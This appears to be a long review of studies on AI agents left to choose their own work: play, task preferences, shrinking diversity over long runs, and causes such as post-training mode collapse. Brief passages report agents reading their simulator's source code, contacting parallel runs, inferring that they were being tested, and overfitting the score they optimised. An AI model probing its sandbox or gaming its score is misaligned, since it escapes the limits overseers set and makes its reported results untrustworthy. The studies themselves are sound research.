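The "naturally curious" file might explain the agents' varied behaviour. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without it and cut their own addition to the system prompt down to a few lines about the folder and the island. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is the best evidence so far that a persona isn't needed for varied behaviour. However, the test was small, and it kept the encouragement in the "Please don't stop" message and in the template for the knowledge file, which is headed "What I Know and I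 Can Do".

Changing the model had a much larger effect. With the full prompt and SOUL.md, five agents using GPT-5.5 in Codex and five using Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code took up far fewer activities. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their own files.

GPT-5 built a project in every one of Szeider's runs, so building projects in one setting evidently doesn't guarantee much activity in another, at least across two versions of OpenAI's models. The harness changed along with the model, so either could explain the difference. Among Claude models in the same harness, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on measures of playful behaviour over ten hours.

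The hourly resets also helped keep the agents active. Cloos and colleagues found that an agent that ran for several hours with only automatic summaries of its conversation did less and less and often fell into idling loops, though they give no figures for this. The rich behaviour they describe comes from thirty one-hour sessions with shared notes, not a single 30-hour stretch.

The measurement is somewhat circular. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the transcripts of agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.7, using a fixed list of activities that Cloos and colleagues had drawn up after watching recordings. They acknowledge that the list limits how much variety they can detect. The labels also ignore anything that lasted under five minutes.

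Cloos and colleagues call the behaviour play because the agents invent rules, repeat activities with variations, pretend and pursue goals for their own sake. They don't claim that the agents enjoy it. According to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, a second-hand news report, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that the paper shows the behaviour is play, a doubt that concerns the mental processes behind it.

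The free time also affected how the agents performed on later tasks. Cloos and colleagues gave the 13 agents a series of one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 newcomers whose notes were blank. One task was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The island's twelve cubes are enough for two towers, but throwing the rock hard creates more cubes, and most of the experienced agents had discovered this. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the 13 newcomers. Experienced agents also placed an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, compared with 3.5 for newcomers. When the task was to build the tallest single column, the two groups did about equally well, and two experienced agents did worse than every newcomer.

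The two groups used the same model, so the difference had to come from the notes. To check, Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of the rock trick from one agent's files. Its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other three tasks stayed the same. Another agent had wrongly written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. After the researchers deleted that claim, it built taller columns. They edited the notes of only three agents, which they chose themselves, but the effects are specific enough to be convincing. An agent's early choices affect what it writes in its notes, and those notes change what it can do later.

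### The agent's own situation as a subject

Eko's island contains nothing about AI, and its agents mostly wrote about cubes and hills. In early runs, before the researchers had sealed the agents off, some read the simulator's source code or came across parallel runs and began to interact with them. Agents also worked out from the names of surrounding folders that they were in an experiment, and started to write notes about what it was testing. Cloos and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but these agents seem to have turned their attention to their own situation once they had evidence about it.

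Agents in the AI Village had a great deal of such evidence. The village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies work alongside one another. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) describes a week in February 2026 when the organisers let every agent choose its own project. By then the village had been running for more than 320 days, and the agents could search its history.

Much of what the agents made was about the village. One agent started a time capsule, which grew to more than 50 documents on the first day. Others expanded an operations handbook from 7 sections to more than 45, compiled a log of 487 past village events, and built a searchable timeline and a graph of who had worked with whom. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which arrived during the week, wrote dozens of essays about how agents coordinate. Eight agents prepared material to mark Claude 3.7 Sonnet's retirement.

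The agents also worked on other projects, such as a checker for calendar files. The organisers had encouraged them to pick "something new and different", but the toolkits for community clean-ups continued the previous goal of getting a park cleaned. Several of the remaining tools reported on the agents' own code repositories.

This is little more than an illustration. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the account, and AI Digest warns that it might contain inaccuracies. Summaries also tend to favour large joint projects over small solitary ones, so we can't tell from this one what share of the week's effort went to the village. The agents could see and join each other's projects, which makes this closer to one observation than to a dozen. In their opening message, the organisers had drawn attention to the village's history by announcing the retirement and describing the agent's long service. They also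 urged the agents not to "sleep, wait, or monitor", so the week is weak evidence about whether the agents would have been active without encouragement.

*OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents in a separate deployment on the chat platform Discord and classed a message as spontaneous if nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes. Over time, spontaneous messages came to make up most of the total. The 15-minute rule would count a slow reply as spontaneous, which may inflate the share somewhat, but the agents evidently kept posting when people stopped writing to them.

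### Choosing between two offered tasks

Experimenters can also offer a model two tasks and see which it chooses. This measures something narrower than free choice, because the experimenters supply the options, but it is much easier to repeat and to compare across models.

Anthropic has published some tests of this kind in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, list the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos, and note that the tests cover only Claude models and five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. Such a test could show that Claude favours hard tasks over easy ones, but not whether it would rather write about ants or about itself.

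Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers on a wider range of choices. Each model had to name its choice and then begin the work, since people's stated preferences often differ from what they do. In one experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The pool consisted of 180 questions from Quora, in nine categories, and 20 artificial ones. To make the artificial ones, the researchers asked models to write whatever they liked, then derived questions that would elicit similar texts.

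Nearly every model chose these artificial "leisure" questions most often. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, and requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low for all 20 models. The gap between the most and least popular categories was typically large enough that a model offered both would choose the more popular one 97% of the time.

The leisure result suggests that models' free writing has something in common with their choices from a list. However, a language-model pipeline generated the leisure questions, while people wrote the Quora ones. Wang and colleagues found that models prefer well-written questions in general, so models may prefer the leisure questions partly for their wording.

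In another experiment, which used tasks from 44 occupations, models tended to choose professional, scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate, retail and finance. The correlation between two models' rankings was around 0.5 to 0.6, lower than the 0.79 for the questions. In a third test, models could do a shorter or a longer version of the same job. They chose the shorter one more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, and the gap was larger in more capable models. If this carries over to agents that choose their own work, they might neglect dull but useful chores, though nobody seems to have tested this over a long run.

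Wang and colleagues also gave each model 20 sessions of "free time", of up to ten turns each, with a command line and web access. They report that different models did different things. So models can largely agree when they rank the same short list of questions, yet still choose different tasks when they have to come up with their own.

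## Does the work narrow further as the agent keeps running?

Two studies followed agents for long enough to measure a trend, and both found that the range of work shrank. In one study, agents on Moltbook were already far more repetitive than people in the first week, and they became slightly more so over the next month. In the other, agents in research loops began with a wide mix of ideas and narrowed steeply.

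Neither setting quite matches a self-directed agent. Moltbook agents have human owners who can change their instructions at any time, and they write posts and comments rather than carry out tasks. In a research loop, a person sets the objective and the agent chooses only how to pursue it. Agents that picked their own work for a week or more appear only in informal accounts, which are much weaker evidence.

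### A month on Moltbook

Lai and colleagues collected 13.5 million posts and comments that 181,585 agents published between 27 January and 15 June 2026. Most accounts posted a few times and stopped. The researchers kept 30,076 accounts that posted at regular intervals, had written at least ten posts or comments, and had taken at most one break of more than a week.

Even among these agents, three quarters were active in only one calendar week. The evidence for a trend therefore comes mainly from the 1,793 agents that posted in each of their first four weeks, about 1% of all agents in the collection.

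The table shows how much the two measures of diversity changed per week of age in this group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Same agent at different ages | Older against younger agents in the same week |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of an agent's own texts | −0.0130 (−0.0151 to −0.0108) | −0.0100 (−0.0130 to −0.0070) |
| Distance to peers | −0.0024 (−0.0034 to −0.0014) | −0.0016 (−0.0034 to 0.0001) |

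An agent's own diversity clearly falls, but only by about 0.04 between the first week and the fourth, while the gap between Moltbook agents and Reddit users is 0.30. At 0.013 a week, an agent would need about 23 weeks to open a gap that large, which is longer than Moltbook had existed when the data ended. So most of the difference between these agents and people is that the agents start out narrow. Lai and colleagues found no decline among Reddit users using the same formula, so a month of posting doesn't automatically lower the score.

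The evidence that agents grow more alike is weaker. The average change in distance to peers is about a fifth as large, and in the same-week comparison it could be zero. Over all the weeks Lai and colleagues observed, only 45% of agents moved closer to their peers. More agents moved significantly away (14%) than significantly closer (8%).

Narrowing within individual agents was more common, though far from universal. Of the 2,612 agents with at least four weeks of data, 65% became less diverse. Tested individually, 13% showed a statistically significant decline in diversity and 7% a significant increase. Among the agents that ranked in the top fifth on both measures, 365 had at least four weeks of data, and 294 of these showed no significant fall in rank. This is only weak evidence that their ranks held steady, because a few weekly ranks are not enough to detect a modest decline.

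#### What happens when agents drop out

Including every agent would probably have hidden the trend on Moltbook. In their first week, the 30,076 regular agents had a median diversity of 0.17, compared with 0.52 for the 2,525 that lasted at least four weeks and had an identifiable owner. The agents that left early had evidently been very repetitive from the start. As they left, the average diversity of the agents still active would tend to rise with age, even if each of those agents was narrowing.

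Following a fixed group avoids this problem, but it also limits the result to unusually varied and persistent agents. We don't know whether the short-lived agents would have narrowed if they had stayed, though many of them had little room to narrow.

It's also unclear whether the narrowing continues after the first month. Lai and colleagues followed 520 agents for eight weeks and found an average decline of only 0.005 a week. This adds up to about 0.04, roughly what the larger group lost in four weeks, which suggests that the narrowing slows over time. But the same-week comparison for the 520 agents gives a steeper decline of 0.015 a week, which suggests that it doesn't slow.

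Part of the disagreement comes from a change after April 8, when the diversity of posts rose at the same time for agents of every age. Lai and colleagues attribute the late recovery in the eight-week group to this change. Their data also became less complete at that point. One of their crawlers stopped later that month, and a crawl in June recovered only the posts that were still online, so they have about 59% of the posts from that period. If moderators or users deleted the most repetitive posts, the remainder would look more varied than what the agents wrote, but this is a guess. Only 7% of the eight-week data comes from after the change, so the missing posts may not explain the whole discrepancy.

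#### How much of this is the agent?

Agents that started three weeks apart each narrowed in range over their own first weeks, so a platform-wide event can't explain the pattern. Something about being on Moltbook longer seems to reduce an agent's range.

Owners, rather than the model itself, could have caused the narrowing by switching models, giving the agent a narrower job, or writing some of the posts themselves, and Moltbook doesn't record any of this. On average, comments made up about half of what the agents that lasted wrote, so changes in the posts they were answering could also explain some of the narrowing. Lai and colleagues call their results observational and don't claim to have identified a cause.

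### Research loops that run out of ideas

He and colleagues ran research loops without a human owner or a social feed. In most runs the model was Claude Opus 4.7, and the harness ran each edited version of the code for up to five minutes before keeping or rejecting it. The researchers ran each of four tasks at least three times: pretraining a small language model, training a model to follow instructions, training one to solve grade-school maths problems, and improving the prompts for a fixed model.

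Over 500 iterations, the variety of the edits as text hardly changed, but the number of active clusters of edits with similar purposes fell by 50% to 70%. On the instruction task, mechanism entropy fell to 1.18 nats by iteration 300. An agent that used e^H categories equally would have an entropy of H nats, so this fall is like going from 5.8 equally used categories to 3.3.

In the first 50 or so iterations of the pretraining task, the agent tried a broad mix of changes to the optimiser, the architecture and the data. By iteration 200, 74% of accepted edits adjusted the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule. He et al. checked this figure with a simple program that reads the code changes without using a language model, and got 71%. On the maths task, 61% of late edits were variations on either raising the randomness of the model's written reasoning or adding a training objective that covers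 only arithmetic.

The result doesn't depend on one model or one harness. GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, also narrowed on the instruction task, and Llama narrowed the most. A loop built on Aider, an open-source coding agent that writes its edits in a different way, narrowed on it too, with a final entropy of 1.22 nats. In a trial outside machine learning, with only two runs, an agent spent 150 iterations speeding up a log-analysis program. Its clusters fell from 11 to 5, and 66% of its late edits were caching or other small optimisations.

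One longer run suggests that the agent doesn't broaden its work again by itself. After 1,000 iterations on the instruction task, entropy had fallen to 0.94 nats, equivalent to about 2.6 equally used categories, with no sign of a return to variety. The exact figure means little because it comes from a single run.

### When is narrowing harmful?

An agent that settles on a few kinds of change after trying many may have learned which kinds work. To tell useful specialisation from harmful narrowing, we need a measure of success that the agent isn't directly optimising.

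He and colleagues had such a measure, because they also tested each result on benchmarks that the agent never saw. After 300 iterations, the gains inside the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on these held-out tests. On the maths task, for instance, accuracy on the questions that guided the loop rose by 11.7 percentage points, from 31.2% to 42.9%, but accuracy rose by only about 4.5 points on each of two held-out sets, one of science questions and one of harder maths problems.

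The gap might exist only because the held-out tests are harder to improve on. He et al. argue against this because a fixed mismatch would give a constant gap, whereas the observed gap more than tripled between iterations 60 and 300 on the instruction task. I don't think that argument works by itself, since if held-out scores always rose half as much, the gap would also grow as the gains grew.

Their control experiments are more convincing. They separately applied 12 edits known to be useful from published training recipes, and on average 93% of the gain carried over to the held-out tests. For eight edits they designed to exploit the loop's own score, 11% of the gain carried over. The held-out tests can evidently detect a real improvement.

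The agent's persistence achieved little, as a comparison with random edits shows. He et al. ran a version of the loop that drew edits at random from a fixed set of 200, which the same model had written at the start. The held-out figures below are each gain in the loop multiplied by the share that carried over.

| Task | Agent, in the loop | Agent, held-out | Random edits, in the loop | Random edits, held-out |
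|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (nats per token) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.073 | 0.057 |
| Instructions (points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Maths (points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Prompts (points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

On the score it was optimising, the agent gained about twice as much as random editing did. On the held-out tests it was ahead by between 2% and 23%, and even that lead is uncertain because there were so few runs. The models the agent trained did get better, but nearly all of its advantage over random editing was on the optimised score.

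This doesn't prove that narrowing caused the problem. Any process that tries hundreds of edits against one score will tend to overfit that score, even if the edits are varied. But when He and colleagues steered the loop towards neglected kinds of edit, without giving it any held-out scores, the share of the gain that carried over rose substantially. This is the best evidence for a causal role, and it suggests that narrowing probably accounts for part of the gap.

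In the 1,000-iteration run, the share of the gain that carried over fell from 46% at iteration 300 to 31% at iteration 1,000, but this does not necessarily mean the model got worse. The share would have fallen by the same amount if the gain in the loop had grown by half while the held-out gain stayed the same. The extra 700 iterations could therefore have left held-out performance unchanged.

#### Agents without a score

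This test is harder to apply to a self-directed agent, which has no score to overfit. Suppose an agent spends its third week writing only about Roman roads. It might be repeating itself or making progress on the subject, and a diversity measure would give the same value in both cases, so someone has to judge whether the later work adds anything to the earlier work.

One limitation of the Moltbook results is that Lai and colleagues measured how varied the posts were, not how good. They point out that a narrow, stable job will automatically lower an agent's diversity. One owner they interviewed said he valued consistency in agents generally, so he might welcome a falling diversity score.

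Ou compared two Claude agents with no assigned goal and judged that the one that stuck more closely to its subject did better work. Both built cellular automata, the family of simulations that includes the Game of Life. One had an extra instruction to spend most of its time consolidating its existing work, and it went on to more advanced automata and began to explore simulations in continuous space. The other added one unrelated feature after another, and Ou considered its work sprawling. A measure that rewarded only breadth would probably have given this second agent the higher score.

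### A week in which the changes got smaller

Before his experiments with goalless agents, Ou ran a more structured system of four AI agents for a week. A strategist proposed what to build next, an executor wrote the code, a tester checked it, and a documenter wrote up what the others had done. At the end of each round the strategist looked at the results and set new goals, so the system chose its own tasks within a project that Ou had started.

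The early contributions were substantial. As the week went on, the agents turned to adjusting a log's format, renaming a variable, and handling an edge case that could never occur. They kept committing code, so the project would have looked healthy to anyone who checked only the number of commits.

Ou had designed the software to run on a local machine, and he was more struck that the strategist never proposed supporting the cloud or rethinking the overall design. He blames the pipeline's structure. Every round had to end with code that was ready to merge, so no agent could recommend three weeks of redesign.

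This resembles the late stage of He and colleagues' loops, but it is one person's impression of one run, and he gives no counts. We would also expect changes to get smaller in any maturing project, since people usually build the important parts first. The missing cloud proposal is some evidence that larger options remained, although we have only Ou's judgement that it was worth building.

A simpler version of the system behaved differently. Ou removed the tester and the documenter and let the strategist and executor carry on for more than 500 iterations, by which time the code had reached 60,000 or 70,000 lines. The strategist then decided that the application had become "massive" and ordered a large refactor. The executor couldn't manage it, and the application stopped working until later rounds gradually repaired it. So a strategist can make a drastic proposal late in a run, though this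 one was a response to unwieldy code rather than a new idea for something to build.

### Two logs from one agent

A few agents have published accounts of their own long runs. *200 Cycles* and *What 222 Cycles Taught Me About Running an Autonomous Agent* describe the same Claude-based agent, which wakes on a schedule, reads its state from a database, does one thing, records the result and stops. Both are self-reports about a single agent, so they serve here only as illustrations. The agent set many of its own goals, but its user set some.

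In 33 days the agent stored 466 notes on what it had learned. According to *200 Cycles*, the early notes were mostly about the outside world, such as publishing platforms and markets. Later notes were increasingly about its own tools, scheduler and habits. It recorded no observations about its own behaviour patterns in the first 12 days, then 24 in one day. By the end, the notes it was most confident in were about itself and its infrastructure.

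The agent's apparent drift towards itself as a subject may have more ordinary causes. The scheduler failed repeatedly, once for more than five days, and the agent's version-control setup kept losing its work, so there was a lot to learn about both. The confidence scores don't help to separate these explanations, because the agent assigned them itself when it wrote each note and never revisited 67% of the notes.

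The agent's activities also narrowed, mostly because it lacked logins rather than because of its interests. It could write articles and build web pages without help, but it couldn't publish on most platforms without a login. Its rule was to take the first task it could do in its highest-priority goal. As it finished the goals that needed no login, it could complete fewer and fewer of those that remained. It completed 38 goals but got no page views from outside. It then began writing technical guides for GitHub, the one place where it could still publish freely.

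A timing rule concentrated the agent's work even more. Its instructions told it to spend a session only on reflection if more than eight hours had passed since it last reflected. This was sensible while the agent ran every hour, but for ten days in late April the scheduler started it only once or twice a day, so the eight hours had almost always passed. The agent spent 15 of its 16 sessions in that period reflecting. It repeatedly noted the problem but kept following the rule.

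A scheduling fault combined with one badly chosen threshold made the agent look absorbed in introspection to anyone who saw only the log. When an agent's work narrows over a long run, it's worth checking which options the harness left available before attributing the narrowing to the model.

### Runs that stayed broad, and runs that ended too soon

The agent that Ou thought was sprawling is also a counterexample to the idea that agents always narrow. All of its work was on one subject from the first round, so its range of subjects couldn't narrow. But its range of features kept growing over 42 rounds, although additions such as a panel of statistics stayed shallow. Ou published the code but didn't count the features, so we can't say whether the rate of new ones slowed.

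There is a similar hint from the simulated island, where one agent first reached the top of the Spire in its last hour, although the hourly resets may have helped.

Most other studies of agents without a task are too short to show whether the work narrows over time. Szeider's runs lasted ten cycles each. An agent that picked at random among four subjects would cover fewer of them in its last five cycles than in its first five about 29% of the time. A real decline of a few percent a week, like the one on Moltbook, would be too small to detect in a run that short.

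A short run could miss even a steep decline in variety if the decline started late. In He and colleagues' pretraining runs, the edits remained varied for roughly the first 50 iterations, so the researchers would have seen only varied edits if they had stopped after ten.

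## Why do agents return to the same subjects?

Researchers and people who run agents have proposed several causes, and more than one can operate in the same run. The right fix depends on the cause. Clearing an agent's notes should help if the notes keep it on one subject, but will make things worse if the agent repeats itself because it has no record of what it has done.

### A peak learned in training

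A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Ou argues that when the input names no task, the model can rely only on the probabilities it learned in training, so its first choice is a sample from a "prior distribution". If one subject has most of that probability, fresh runs will usually start there. If Ou is right, a default theme should reappear whenever the memory is empty, and models with different training should often have different themes.

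Nachkov and colleagues saw something similar in their small Qwen agent. Over several runs without human input, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers. They describe these as common tasks in the training data. They didn't count how often the tasks appear there, but such tasks are typical of beginners' programming courses.

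Later stages of training can concentrate a model's choices on fewer options. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the two kinds of model on tasks that call for unpredictability. Post-trained models favoured 7 when asked for a random number, and became almost fully predictable in parts of games such as rock-paper-scissors.

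Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured which stages of training make a model's answers less varied. They used 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage, and sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows how much each stage changed the average distance in meaning between answers, as a percentage of the base model's average distance.

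| Stage | "Think" version | "Instruct" version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO) | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38 | 34 |

Six other versions skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

The Think version learned from examples written by only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the training data matters as well as the method. The comparison isn't clean, since Instruct started from the already narrowed Think model and regained some variety. In story writing, the Think version's wording became more varied (from 0.23 to 0.80 on one measure), while its stories became more similar in meaning (diversity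 fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

Some of this loss of variety is harmless, because post-training also removes wrong answers, which are varied. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a coding benchmark and 83% on an instruction-following benchmark. An agent's choice of project has no wrong answers in this sense, so their removal can't explain why its choices narrow.

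#### Why post-training sharpens the peak

A system that maximises its expected reward does best by always giving the highest-scoring answer, even if the second-best scores almost as well. Trainers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this penalty opposes the pressure towards a single outcome but doesn't remove it, and trainers have to tune it carefully to prevent collapse.

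Ratings can also concentrate a model's choice of subjects. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which annotators favoured answers to which a base model already gave high probability, even among equally correct ones. As an invented example, suppose a base model picks one subject 40% of the time and twenty others 3% of the time each. If the reward rises with the logarithm of the original probability, the best policy under the usual penalty for departing from the base model makes each new probability proportional to a power of the old one. With a power of 2, the first subject has a weight of 0.16 and the other twenty have a combined weight of 0.018. The first subject's share therefore rises from 40% to 90%, enough for an observer to call it a default theme.

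Synthetic training text can't be the whole reason for lost variety. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) describes training only on responses written by people. In all four settings, the model covered the range of human responses less well when those responses were weighted by human preference than when they were weighted equally. But post-training doesn't always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports models that were more varied than their target data, depending on the model and the dataset.

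#### Do different models share the same peak?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When the request was for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

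Much of this similarity comes simply from answering the same request. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two or three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. There is also no comparison with people, who might well choose rivers too.

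Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models. In 80.5% of answers, the models compared time to a river. The rest were spread across many other comparisons, including pickpockets, trains and glaciers. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so the published figures probably overstate how uniform models are in general. Still, one dominant answer with many rare alternatives is the pattern we would expect to underlie a default theme.

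None of this work asked an agent to choose its own task. The models agree closely about time, yet Claude kept building the Game of Life while Codex kept building to-do apps. Models may respond alike to a narrow request because they share training text, while their response to "decide for yourself what to do" may depend more on each company's post-training and harness. Nobody has tested this explanation.

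### Reading its own past

An agent reads its earlier plans before it makes new ones, so a nearly random first choice could shape all its later ones. If this explanation is right, identical agents should settle on different subjects, and an agent that loses its notes should stop returning to its old subject.

In *AutoPersonas*, Li (2026) studied this problem in fictional characters whose lives a model writes day by day. The harness stores a summary of the character's current life and includes it in the prompt. The model writes new events that fit the summary, and the harness uses those events to update it. This loop can lead to what Li calls "self-locking", in which events keep arriving but the character stays among the same places, relationships and unresolved decisions. In a simulation of three years, for example, a student who was unsure about further study kept collecting rankings, deadlines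 and interview plans without deciding anything.

In a larger test, eight models each wrote five events a day for 40 simulated days, all for the same character. Li reports that on average 95% to 98% of the events in a five-day window belonged to a category of action that had appeared earlier. This is almost no evidence of narrowing, because the models used only 10 or 11 categories. Picking among 11 categories at random for 40 days would also give an average of about 95%, since nearly all of them would soon have appeared.

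Counting the events by theme is more informative. The 200 events in each run covered only 24 to 42 themes, and the five most common themes made up 35% to 57.5% of events. GPT added 14 themes in the first ten days and only nine in the remaining thirty. This looks like real concentration, although even a writer with steady interests adds fewer new themes over time.

It is less clear that reading past output caused the repetition. One of the models wrote 63 events about caring for the character's father, probably largely because the character has a father who needs care. Li acknowledges that the test doesn't separate the models' tendencies from the character's. The figures for GPT in this test are also identical to those Li gives elsewhere for a generator with "no runtime feedback", including the number of new themes in each ten-day block. If both sets of figures come from the same run, the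 model may have read much less of its own past output than the explanation requires. A fuller version of the loop, which did feed events back into the summary, repeated its themes less (61.8% of events against 88.0%), though the two versions differed in other ways.

Li also raised one model's sampling temperature from 0.75 to 1.0 to make its choices more random. The model used the same 11 categories, and the top three kept the same 55.5% share. It wrote fewer events about the father and more about the character's creative project. This is thin evidence because Li ran each setting only once, but it gives no sign that randomness alone widens the range. Li's company, Latrix, runs a commercial system meant to prevent self-locking, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is serious.

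The best evidence that an agent's notes shape its later work still comes from the simulated island, where deleting a note changed what agents could build. Notes can also widen an agent's range. The agent that consulted a log of its recent activities spread its sessions almost perfectly evenly, and the island agent that drew pictures checked its list in order to pick a new shape. The effect depends on whether the agent treats its notes as a plan to continue or as a list of things already done.

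### A toy model of early choices

The Pólya urn, a simple model from probability theory, illustrates what happens when each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. It doesn't describe any particular agent.

Suppose an agent can work in five domains, each with a weight of 1, and picks a domain with probability proportional to its weight. Each time the agent picks a domain, that domain's weight increases by 1. On the first choice, each domain has a 1/5 chance of being picked. The picked domain then has 2 of the 6 units of weight, so the agent picks it again on the second choice with probability 1/3.

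In this model, any two choices are as likely to match as the first two, however far apart they are. Over a long run, the chance that two choices match is the sum of the squared shares of the five domains, so the expected sum is 1/3. For an agent that always chose evenly among the domains, the sum would be 5 × (1/5)² = 1/5.

A model with stronger feedback adds *a* units for each choice instead of one. The chosen domain then has 1 + *a* of the 5 + *a* units, and the expected sum of squared shares is (1 + *a*)/(5 + *a*).

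| Weight added per choice | Expected sum of squared shares | Average evenness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 44% |
| 20 | 0.84 | 17% |

So an agent that starts with no favourite domain can still end up doing most of its work in one. That domain will differ from run to run, unlike a default theme, which stays the same.

In this model, choices 251 to 300 are, on average, exactly as varied as choices 1 to 50, because the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on the order of its choices. Each run settles into its own mix early and stays there. This kind of feedback could help explain why 13 identical agents on the island diverged, but not why the range of choices kept shrinking in He and colleagues' research loops.

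The agent settles permanently on one domain only if feedback grows faster than the weight. Suppose the agent picks domains in proportion to the square of their weight. After one choice, the chosen domain has a squared weight of 4 and the other four have 1 each, so the chance of a repeat is 4/8, or 50%. After ten choices in the same domain, it is 121/125, or 97%, compared with 73% in the original model. Eventually the agent chooses the same domain every time, and in about 12% of runs it never leaves the domain it picked first.

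An agent's harness could plausibly produce this stronger kind of feedback. If an automatic summary keeps the main subject of a long conversation and drops the minor ones, a subject that took up 60% of the work might take up 90% of the summary.

Training can also reinforce a model's existing preferences. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) analyses STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions. If two correct solutions have probabilities p and q, and all correct solutions together have probability ρ, the logarithm of p/q grows at a rate of (p − q)/ρ. The more likely solution therefore becomes increasingly dominant, until the model gives only that one. In the paper's analysis of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, correct solutions keep their relative probabilities on average, but chance in the sampling can still make them drift. A model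 could therefore start work with a strong preference that came partly from chance in training, and then reinforce it by reading its own notes.

### Repeats caused by missing records

An agent can also repeat a task because it has no record of doing it, as Nachkov and colleagues' agent did after failing to log a finished task. If this is the cause, the repeats should be close copies of earlier work, appear only after the agent loses its context, and stop when its records improve. This explanation can't account for an agent that keeps returning to one subject while its whole history is still in its context.

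A user's guidance can also stop working if the agent doesn't record it. When a user told the Qwen agent to choose more novel tasks, it adjusted its next task sensibly. But it didn't store the advice, and the effect was gone in later runs.

Keeping a record doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. Commit's *3,000 Tasks, 6,773 Reflections, and the Same Mistake Six Times* describes a Claude-based agent that ran for 38 days in March and April 2026. The agent wrote the account itself, so it is only an illustration. The agent tried six times to post to Reddit with credentials that didn't exist, even though its stored rules prohibited retrying when infrastructure was missing and it had written a reflection after each failure.

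The same agent created 44 tasks to publish a single blog post. The post needed approval from the agent's human operator, which never came. Each failed task led to a follow-up task to check for approval, which also failed and led to another. In this case the agent repeated itself because each failure left an instruction in its records to try again.

### Work whose success is easy to check

An agent might favour jobs where it can tell whether it has succeeded. It can check in seconds whether a website is up, but not whether an essay it wrote is good. If this explains why agents return to the same subjects, giving an agent a quick test for a neglected kind of work should lead it to do more of it.

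In *We Ran an Autonomous Agent for 38 Days*, a short version of the Commit account, Pico claims that the agent spent about 69% of its time on monitoring because checking has a lower risk of failure. The figure is based on 1,192 monitoring tasks and 520 building tasks, so it measures task counts rather than time. Monitoring makes up about 70% of those two groups combined, but only 39% of all 3,083 tasks.

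According to the longer account, the agent failed 13.4% of the tasks it chose and 5.6% of the tasks its human operator gave it. The operator supplied only 4.6% of the tasks, or about 142, so the 5.6% is about eight failures. With so few, the long-run rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 11%. The two groups also contained different kinds of tasks, and the agent's group probably includes all 44 attempts at that blog post.

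The agent's own tasks failed more often than the operator's. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the idea that the agent favoured work that was safe and easy to verify, since such work should fail less often. Commit attributes the difference to poor task selection, because the agent kept creating tasks that depended on credentials or approvals it didn't have.

*200 Cycles* reports the opposite result for another agent, which completed 78% of the goals it set itself and 43% of those its user set. The totals imply that the user set only about seven goals, of which the agent completed three. That account also attributes the difference to what the agent had access to. Both self-reports are therefore weak evidence about whether agents seek out work they can check.

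The research loops in He et al. are better evidence, since those agents settled on the kinds of edit that raised their score. But the harness imposed that score as the test of success, so we still don't know what an agent would do if it had to define success itself.

### Surroundings that offer little else

Agents sometimes return to the same subjects because they have few other options. In *200 Cycles*, missing credentials limited what the agent could work on. It completed every goal that depended only on its own files and code, but only about 40% of those that needed an outside platform. Nine of its 47 goals were blocked because it lacked five credentials. If the owner had supplied them, its work would very likely have become more varied without any change to the model or the agent's notes.

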